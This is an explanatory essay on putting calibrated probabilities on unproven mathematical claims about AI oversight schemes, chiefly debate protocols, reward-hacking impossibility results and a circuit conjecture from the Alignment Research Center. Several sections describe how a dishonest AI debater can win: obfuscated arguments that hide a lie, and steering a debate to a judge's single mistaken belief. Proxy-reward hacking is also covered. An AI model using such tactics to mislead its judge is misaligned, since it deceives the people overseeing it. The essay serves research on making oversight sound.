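# Calibrated probabilities for unproven mathematical claims about AI alignment schemes

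## What it means to put a probability on a mathematical claim

Some research on making advanced AI systems safe is mathematical. Researchers describe a procedure for supervising an AI system, build a formal model of it and try to prove that the procedure works in the model. Often they get stuck at a conjecture, a precisely stated claim that nobody has proved or refuted. The claim is usually already true or false, and no experiment will change which. But people who have to choose between procedures cannot always wait for a proof, so they would like to know how likely the claim is to be true. The literature on whether a person or a machine can supply a trustworthy probability for such a claim goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

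One such claim, now proven, is that honest play wins the following game. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge about a question too hard for the judge to answer alone. Alice answers yes or no, splits her answer into smaller claims and states which of those are true. Bob can then show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case she loses at once, or he can pick one of the smaller claims for her to split in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the single claim that remains. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, meaning the best policy whatever the other one does. If Alice's answer is right and a sturdy enough argument for it exists, she always wins by telling the truth. If her answer is wrong, Bob wins with overwhelming probability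 by following the rules honestly, provided that they repeat the game enough times.

That proof dates from October 2026, but developers had reason to want an answer long before. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate and rested it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. A variant from 2024 avoids this problem, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. So a developer in 2024 could use that variant, which was supported by a theorem, or hope that some less demanding scheme was sound. To choose between them,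 the developer needed a probability for the less demanding scheme's honesty claim before there was a proof. If the harm from a failure would have been fifty times the benefit of using the less demanding scheme, that scheme was worth choosing only if the probability was above 0.98.

Publishing a proof does not raise the probability of its claim to 1. An earlier preprint of that 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its present authors found and fixed. New questions of the same kind also keep arising. For example, Li and colleagues leave open whether some other protocol can work without the limit on sensitivity. A probability for any of these claims is not the probability that a trained system will behave honestly, because the theorems concern idealised players. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether their own claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

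Debate is one example of an oversight scheme, a procedure by which a weaker judge supervises the answers of a more capable AI system. The judge's verdicts serve as the training signal, so what the system learns depends on which behaviour wins under the rules. A mathematician could put a probability on a claim about such a scheme, and so could a non-agentic predictor, an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals for its answers to serve. The research organisation LawZero proposes such a predictor as the core of its Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call it honest, meaning calibrated and non-strategic, though it can still be wrong. The lack of goals matters for questions about oversight because a system that stood to gain from a weak scheme would have a reason to overstate the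 odds that the scheme works.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster's credences can be good in two largely unrelated ways, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims they give probability p, a share p turn out true. A forecaster discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false, whatever the exact numbers.

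Four measures are common. Here pᵢ is the probability of claim i, yᵢ is its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), and N is the number of claims.

- The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.
- The log score is the mean of −ln(pᵢ) over true claims and −ln(1 − pᵢ) over false ones, all averaged together. Zero is again perfect, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.693. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to a claim that proves true gets an infinitely bad score, which is harsh on people who like to call conjectures obviously false.
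- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bands, takes the gap in each band between the mean forecast and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of forecasts in each band.
- AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1 means a perfect ranking.

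Under the Brier and log scores, but not the other two, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her actual credence. For the Brier score, suppose her credence is q and she states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q.

Now take ten conjectures, of which three turn out true, and two forecasters, Carol and Dan.

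| Claim | Outcome | Carol | Carol's squared error | Dan | Dan's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | true | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | true | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 4 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 6 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 8 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
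| 9 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 10 | false | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 3 of 10 true | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.314 |

Carol knows only that about three in ten claims of this sort turn out to be true. She gives ten of them a probability of 0.3 each, and three turn out to be true, so she is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Her AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a true claim and a false one is a tie, which means her forecasts can't help anyone choose between two of these claims.

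Dan is far too confident. His Brier score of 0.314 is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 0.5 for every claim, and his log score is 0.823 against Carol's 0.611. His 0.9 band has two claims and a gap of 0.1, his 0.8 band has three claims and a gap of 0.8 − 1/3, or 0.467, and his 0.6 band has five claims and a gap of 0.6. His ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.02 + 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.46. But he ranks the claims almost perfectly. Three true claims and seven false ones make 21 pairs. Claims 1 and 2 rank above all seven false claims, and claim 3 ranks above five and ties with two. With each tie counting as half, the total is 20 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.95.

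Dan's fault is also easier to repair. Replacing his 0.9 with 1, his 0.8 with one third and his 0.6 with 0 gives a Brier score of 0.067, much better than Carol's. That score overstates his skill because the correction was chosen using the same outcomes it is scored on, but someone with a long record of his earlier forecasts and their outcomes could make a similar correction in advance. This kind of correction wouldn't improve Carol's forecasts.

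ECE needs careful interpretation in small samples. If a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to each of ten independent claims, exactly three will come true only about 27% of the time, so her ECE will usually be above zero by chance. ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Grouping all of Dan's same forecasts into one wide band would lower his ECE from 0.46 to 0.42.

Dan is invented, but a real forecaster, the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, resembles him. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model state its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. Its mean forecast over 87 conjectures was 0.617, but it settled only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, and its AUROC was a respectable 0.714.

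### Why standard probability theory gives every theorem a 1

Carol's 0.3 is a perfectly sensible thing to say about a conjecture. It also breaks the laws of probability.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives three rules that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences must obey. A trivially true sentence has probability 1. Equivalent sentences have the same probability. For any two sentences A and B, P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A). If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). This constraint is harmless in ordinary life. For example, someone who is 40% sure it will rain on Monday should be at least 40% sure it will rain this week.

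In mathematics, the same inequality forces every theorem to have probability 1. The claim that 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1 and, like every claim, implies every theorem, so no theorem can have a lower probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The rules of probability require this claim to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so they rule out the natural answer of one in ten. A reasoner who accepted the usual axioms and followed these rules would have had to give the theorem of Li and colleagues probability 1 in 2018, and even in 1950. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

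Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) identifies this with the assumption of unbounded computation. Real reasoners have bounded computation, so they have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from axioms they already know. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program is known. If someone is unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, she can resolve her uncertainty only by looking at the coin. If she is unsure because the program computes whether a far-off digit of π is even, she can find the answer by calculation alone.

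Good in 1950, Ian Hacking in 1967 and others since have proposed weaker rules, such as requiring the inequality to hold only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This allows an answer of one in ten, but also nearly any other answer, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open how to assign probabilities before the proof is found. Their own proposal, logical induction, treats credences as market prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit. Some rules should still apply, because somebody who has not run a program can see that it cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so her credences in the two outcomes should not add up to more than 1.

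### Does such a credence mean anything?

A sceptic can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is fixed. Nothing random happens when a computer works it out, and there is no population of universes in which it differs, so the statement that it has a one in ten chance of being a 7 describes nothing. On this view, probability theory correctly assigns such claims a probability of 0 or 1, and a credence in between is a confused way of admitting ignorance.

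It seems meaningful to give a probability to a claim whose truth is already settled. A coin that has landed under somebody's hand is already heads or tails, but hardly anyone thinks it meaningless to call the odds even. A credence describes the person who holds it, and the bets that person would accept give it meaning. Imagine a share that pays $1 if an unknown digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay 5 cents for it but not 20 has a credence between 5% and 20%, whether the digit is random or fixed by mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret probabilities this way, so a credence of 50% means willingness to buy or sell such a share at 50 cents.

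Such credences also change with evidence, and the change can be calculated with ordinary arithmetic. In the comments under Yuan's essay, David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, imagines somebody who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. Suppose she had put a 10% probability on the formula being both wrong and able to pass. Her new credence is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Her new evidence is a consequence of the formula she had already written down, rather than an observation of the outside world, and a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known it.

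Betting arguments show that a credence means something, but they don't show which credence to have. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a person can guard against every Dutch book only by knowing all the consequences of her beliefs. A bookmaker with a bigger computer can always beat her on digits of π.

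Frequencies are a natural basis for such a probability. A reasoner with nothing better to go on should match the rate at which similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as a mark of good reasoning and trace the idea to Leonard Savage in 1967. About a tenth of the computed digits of π are 7s, so the reasoner would give a probability of 1 in 10 that an uncomputed digit is a 7. But the probability depends on which claims count as similar. By the prime number theorem, a whole number near 10¹⁰⁰ has a chance of about 1 in 230 of being prime. If the number is odd and we class it with other odd numbers, the same number has a chance of about 1 in 115. If it is also not divisible by 3 or 5 and we narrow the class to match, the chance is about 1 in 61.

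It is clear how to narrow the class for claims about primes, but not for claims about oversight schemes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists an open problem about an exponential-time algorithm on which a debate theorem depends. The institute thinks this is "likely necessary" and asks researchers to prove it or find a counterexample. This claim could be grouped with conjectures that some task needs a lot of computation, or with researchers' hunches about the limits of their own proofs, and the share of true claims might be very different in the two groups. The word "likely" is also too vague to score, since it could mean 0.6 or 0.95.

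Interpreting a probability on a mathematical claim as betting odds is enough to give it meaning. We can also test a forecaster's probabilities against how often the claims turn out to be true, but only over many claims. If someone gives 0.8 to a single conjecture about debate and it turns out false, that alone shows very little about her forecasting.

### Truth, a given solver, and a date

Another problem with betting on a conjecture is that the bet may never pay out. If the conjecture is true but nobody ever proves it, the holder of a share gets nothing. A buyer who thinks about this will offer less than her credence in the conjecture, so her price will not measure that credence.

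"How likely is this conjecture?" can mean how likely the claim is to be true, how likely a given solver, such as a particular research team or language model, is to prove or refute it, or how likely it is that anyone will have done so by a certain date. These probabilities can differ widely. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. It shows that proving a lower bound as modest as log(n) + 6 bits, for some problem that computers can solve efficiently, would yield new lower bounds on circuit size, an area where progress is notoriously slow. A researcher could consistently give such a bound a 0.9 chance of being true and a 0.02 chance of being proved by 2030.

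Ignoring mistaken proofs, the probability that somebody proves a claim by a given date is P(true) × P(proof by then, if true), so it can't exceed the credence in the claim. The probability that somebody either proves or disproves the claim can exceed that credence. For example, a conjecture with a credence of 0.05 may be almost certain to be disproved within the year if a computer search for counterexamples is already running.

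The experiment by Khaitan and colleagues shows all three. The model forecast whether it would settle each conjecture, either with a complete proof or with a counterexample. It settled nine of the 87, or 10%. Other people settled three more after the model had made its forecasts, bringing the total to 14%. Nobody knows how many of the 87 are true, because 75 remain open. The Brier score of 0.351 therefore measures how well the model knew its own abilities. A model could score badly while having excellent credences about geometry, or score well while having poor ones.

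Different people need different probabilities. A developer who is about to rely on an oversight scheme wants the probability that the claim behind it is true. A funder with a list of open problems cares more about the probability that a given team will settle one. Even a claim that is probably false can be worth funding, because a counterexample is useful too.

The probability that a claim is true is the number the developer wants, but it is the hardest to check because only settled claims have known outcomes. Suppose that 60 out of 100 conjectures are true and that a forecaster gives each one a probability of 0.6. Over ten years, mathematicians prove 10 of the 60 true conjectures and find counterexamples to 20 of the 40 false ones, which is plausible where a search can turn up a counterexample but a proof takes a new idea. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all 100 conjectures,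 but she looks badly overconfident on the 30 settled ones because only a third of them are true. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how much more likely false claims are to be settled than true ones, and that estimate has to account for the 70 conjectures that remain unsettled.

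## Which claims about alignment schemes are mathematical

Few claims about AI alignment schemes are mathematical. A claim qualifies only if someone has written down a formal model that specifies who the players are, how much each can compute, and how the judge decides. "Debate makes AI systems honest" has no such model, so it can't be proved or refuted. Some narrower claims qualify, and most of them are about debate.

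### Debate with unlimited and limited players

Irving and colleagues proved the first of these in 2018. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. They put no limit on what the debaters can compute. They showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge of this kind for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Without a debate, the same judge could handle only questions it can answer itself (the class P) or questions whose solutions it can check when given them (the class NP).

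The short proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE question has the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that...", ending in a quick check. Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and the judge runs the check, so Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied such games in 1981 under other names.

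Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are up to some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on until only one number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

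In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge who reads on the order of log n bits of a debate, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because it allows some fixed advice for each question length. Their example of around 20 bits for a million-bit question leaves out a constant factor. If checking the original debate takes a circuit of size n³, their bound for the same question is about 63 bits.

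Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time and models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. If a machine with access to this oracle can solve a problem in T steps, then there is a debate in which the honest side always wins using on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge asks the oracle only a constant number of questions, however large T is. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks that one step. The theorem also needs cross-examination, in which the judge can question a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate.

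People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem in the 2023 paper has an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the machine is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability in the oracle shifts by at most δ, the machine's chance of answering yes shifts by less than Kδ. The honest side then wins at least three times in five, and the judge asks on the order of K² questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof, and it is probably the most thoroughly checked theorem in the area. The number of questions is constant for a fixed K, but it is large. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up, so for K = 1 settling one debate takes about 20 million human answers. The Lean version has different constants,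 and people proving asymptotic theorems have little reason to keep constants low.

### Can honesty be as cheap as dishonesty?

The 2023 theorems require Alice to write out the whole argument. When the argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to split the question recursively, which again allows the trick Barnes described, obfuscated arguments. The problem can be stated purely in terms of computation: is there a protocol in which every dishonest strategy loses to some honest strategy that needs only modestly more computing power?

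If factoring large numbers is hard, a dishonest debater in simple recursive debate can easily tell a lie that an honest debater can't easily refute. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is composite without revealing a factor. Alice claims anyway that x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, while Alice needed almost no computation to lie.

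In prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns a probability to every claim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gets a reward proportional to his error. In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a probability of 1/q of containing a factor. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she will most likely pick an interval where Bob is off by only 1/q. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by at most 1/q².

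The theorem needs a condition called ρ-stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the conclusion follows the majority. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. With q subclaims ρ never has to exceed q, and the condition is useful when ρ is much smaller. For debates with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things:

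- Suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and that her way of splitting is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob is a circuit whose size is on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², and each gate may call on Alice's own strategy.

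Therefore, if the conditions hold on nearly all questions and Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob responds, then in equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The second result does not require stability, so an unstable argument loses even if it is correct, which is the safer kind of failure.

The earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities where the corrected definition uses the separate probability of each subclaim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists the older definition on its research agenda and asks whether it is the right one. The limit on sensitivity in Li and colleagues' theorem plays a similar role.

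### Hopes that turned out false

Some settled claims are negative results. A developer who cannot write down exactly what she wants may hope to train a system on a simpler proxy reward that is at least harmless to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly impossible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected total of one reward and lowers that of the other. In any environment, if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies (those that look only at the current state), and neither treats all policies alike, then they rank every policy in the same order, so the proxy does not simplify anything.

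A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums are not rescaled versions of each other, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. A system that can randomise freely can make that change.

Suppose a system can give reply A, B or C. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If the system must always give the same reply, the proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the true order of two replies, though it scores A and B equally. If the system can randomise, it can give A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, which earns 0.6 on both scales. Switching to always giving B then raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

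This result depends on having so many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a companion theorem by Skalse and colleagues: apart from a degenerate case, every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. For systems that plan with a learned model of the world, the 2026 paper proves a similar impossibility, but without this exception for finite sets. The definition of hackability is also very strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would produce either of them. So the theorem does not show that every simplified reward will go wrong in practice.

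Researchers also hoped to do without the second debater. In an interactive proof, a single powerful system convinces a weak judge by answering its questions. Such proofs cover all of PSPACE when the task is purely mathematical, but the known techniques fail when the computation consults human judgement as a black box. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work for all such computations. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the judge has to check them all.

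Chen and colleagues then recovered part of what that result had ruled out. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For such computations a single prover is enough, and if the prover is limited to polynomial time, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε oracle questions. Robustness is similar to ρ-stability in that both exclude long arguments whose conclusion can depend on a single step, such as most mathematical proofs.

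### An open conjecture in full

The best-developed open claim comes from *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025). It formalises the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, networks of logic gates in which the output always determines the input. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

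- for every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

A random circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Every gate performs one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits, chosen at random. The wiring between layers is also random, with each of the 3n wires feeding exactly one gate per layer.

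A circuit like this is very unlikely to have property P by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. But some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones, and the advice for it could be a statement of that fact. The Center is betting that every circuit with property P has a structure that short advice can describe. V would check heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

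The Alignment Research Center needed several attempts to find a statement worth conjecturing. The first, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was close to worthless because V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. The Center admits that a clever sampling method might trivialise the present version too, in which case it would reword the conjecture. The post is careful but still contains errors. In one footnote, the Center turns an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and concludes that the new circuit has property P if and only if some input makes the old one output 1. The construction actually gives P if and only if no input makes the old circuit output 1.

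As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed wide neural networks with random weights as another setting for the conjecture. They showed that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, averages to zero over a normal distribution. Neyman has also reported experiments in which small circuits with property P, generated by a method another commenter had suggested, had very obvious structure. This is slight evidence, since structure is hard to hide in a small circuit.

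The rest of the open problems are mostly not claims yet. Of the ten that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists under debate, two come close: whether Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate can be smaller than the proof allows, and whether the exponential-time method for constructing him is necessary. Most of the other eight are requests for a better protocol or definition, which can't be true or false. Another problem in the agenda is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) but not efficiently learnable, but "natural" is left undefined. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* sets out a research programme for estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to show up in samples, not a specific claim. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, describes a conjecture that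 an algorithm exploiting a system's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling can. A forecaster would need to know which quantities and which algorithms before assigning it a probability.

### Logical form and independence

How a claim can be settled depends on its logical form. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, such as "this proxy is unhackable" or "every circuit with property P has advice that this particular V accepts". The counterexample may be hard to find, but it is routine to check.

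An asymptotic claim is harder to refute than an ordinary universal one. If someone claims that a judge needs only a constant number of questions and a colleague finds a case that needs a million, the claim could still be true with a larger constant. The colleague has to show that the number of questions grows without limit. If the claim specifies the constant, it is an ordinary universal claim, and one case that exceeds the constant refutes it.

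By contrast, an existence claim, such as "some protocol makes honesty computationally easy without a stability condition", can be proved with one protocol and a proof that it works, but refuting it requires ruling out every possible protocol. The no-coincidence conjecture also has this form, since it claims that some V exists. A circuit on which one V fails would eliminate only that V. As Neyman has pointed out, someone could refute the conjecture by showing that every V fails on some circuit, without exhibiting any such circuit.

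The open claim about the length of debates is also an existence claim. It says that some problem in P requires the judge to read at least log n + 6 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed why this is hard to prove. For any problem that a circuit of size s can solve, Alice can write down the value at every gate and Bob can name a gate where she made a mistake. The judge then reads log s + 3 bits, which are the gate's name and three values. If the problem requires the judge to read at least log n + 6 bits, s must be at least 8n. The best lower bound on circuit size that anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

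Some claims may be independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The Alignment Research Center thinks that its conjecture, if true, is probably independent, because there may be no way to rule out that some structureless circuit has property P by chance. This guess is unproven, and it is in tension with the AISI agenda, whose first problem under heuristic arguments is to prove the conjecture.

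The conjecture could be independent of the axioms and still have an answer. A fixed algorithm V, with explicit limits on its running time and advice length, can fail only on some particular circuit or at some particular size, so a finite though enormous search would find and prove any failure. If the axioms cannot refute the claim that V works, V must therefore work. This reasoning does not extend to the whole conjecture, because no finite search covers every possible V. Most mathematicians would still hold that the conjecture is true or false, because it is about finite circuits. It therefore seems safe enough to assume that every precise alignment claim has an answer, but not that somebody will eventually find it.

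Refuting the conjecture would be no easier. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a problem have short checkable proofs, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. But if it were true, a perfect V would exist, and the no-coincidence conjecture would hold as long as at least 99% of random circuits lack property P. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, unless random circuits behave very differently from what everyone expects. That would in turn settle the most famous open problem in computer science by proving that P and NP differ. If the Center is right about independence, the usual axioms can settle the conjecture only if it is false.

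### When the theorem holds and the scheme fails

The debate about primes shows how a theorem can hold while the property people want does not. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and the judge wrongly believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is correct, and 11 for the rest. Bob, who is honest, disputes the 11, since the true count is 10. They keep halving the range until only 91 is left. Alice says it is prime, the judge agrees, and Alice wins. If she had truthfully said 25, a dishonest Bob could have steered the debate to 91 and beaten her.

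This does not affect the theorem, which guarantees that there is some judge for whom optimal play counts the primes. This judge is a different one, for whom optimal play counts the numbers that the judge believes to be prime. Being right nearly all the time does not help much either, because a dishonest debater needs only one mistake, and a judge who is wrong about one number in a million makes about 18 trillion mistakes among the numbers up to 2⁶⁴.

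Irving and colleagues discuss such weaknesses in real judges, including people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The 2023 theorem about random answers does not solve this problem, because it covers answers that vary from person to person, and in the example everyone could be wrong about 91. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on some set of questions. AISI still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

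The theorems prove that good strategies exist or describe an equilibrium, but a training run may never reach either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins. In prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob with an algorithm that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers that the debate is supposed to find. The upper bound on Bob's size is also enormous. With ten subclaims per level, five levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, it is about 4.5 × 10²² gates for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. A much smaller Bob may be enough, but the theorem does not prove that.

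Even a successful training run gives a guarantee only on average over some distribution of questions. If ε is 0.01, Alice may be wrong on almost 5% of them, and the theorem doesn't rule out that these are the most important ones. Users may also ask kinds of questions that did not come up in training.

### The claims so far

The table states each claim in the form that somebody designing an oversight scheme would like to be true.

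| Claim | Logical form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With optimal play and a suitable polynomial-time judge, debate solves every PSPACE problem | existence of a judge for each problem | proved, 2018 |
| An honest debater limited to polynomial time can win when a full human-checkable argument exists | asymptotic | proved, 2023 |
| Honest answers win in prover-estimator debate if arguments are stable | universal, with an asymptotic bound | published 2025 with an error; corrected version proved by July 2026 |
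| A judge can settle any PSPACE debate by reading on the order of log n bits | asymptotic | proved, February 2026 |
| One system can prove robust oracle computations to a judge who asks few questions | asymptotic | proved, July 2026 |
| Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters if arguments are not too sensitive | universal | proved, October 2026 |
| A proxy reward can be unhackable over all stationary policies without ranking them exactly as the true reward does | existence | refuted, 2022 |
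| One system can efficiently prove any oracle computation to a judge | universal over computations | refuted, 2025 |
| Surprising circuits always have short, checkable explanations (computational no-coincidence) | existence | open since 2025; perhaps independent |
| A polynomial-time method can construct Bob in prover-estimator debate | existence | open; AISI expects it to be false |
| Some protocol makes honesty cheap without limits on stability or sensitivity | existence | open |
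| A natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable | existence | open; "natural" undefined |

A longer search would find more variants of these results, but probably not many more distinct ones. Eight settled claims are far too few to test a forecaster on, and most were first published with their proofs, so nobody had a chance to forecast them. Six of the eight came out the way a designer would hope, but that may partly reflect which problems researchers choose to work on and which results they manage to prove and publish.

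## Theories of coherent belief about unproven sentences

Logicians have tried to work out what rules sensible credences about mathematics should obey, and then to find an algorithm that obeys them. An algorithm proven to behave well might deserve some trust even before it has a track record. Such algorithms exist, but the proofs guarantee nothing about any particular forecast.

### Gaifman's conditions

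In 1964 Haim Gaifman set out conditions for credences relative to a fixed list of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every theorem must have probability 1. If the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their separate probabilities. Logicians call credences that meet these conditions coherent. The conditions amount to Yuan's rules, with "provable from the axioms" in place of "trivially true".

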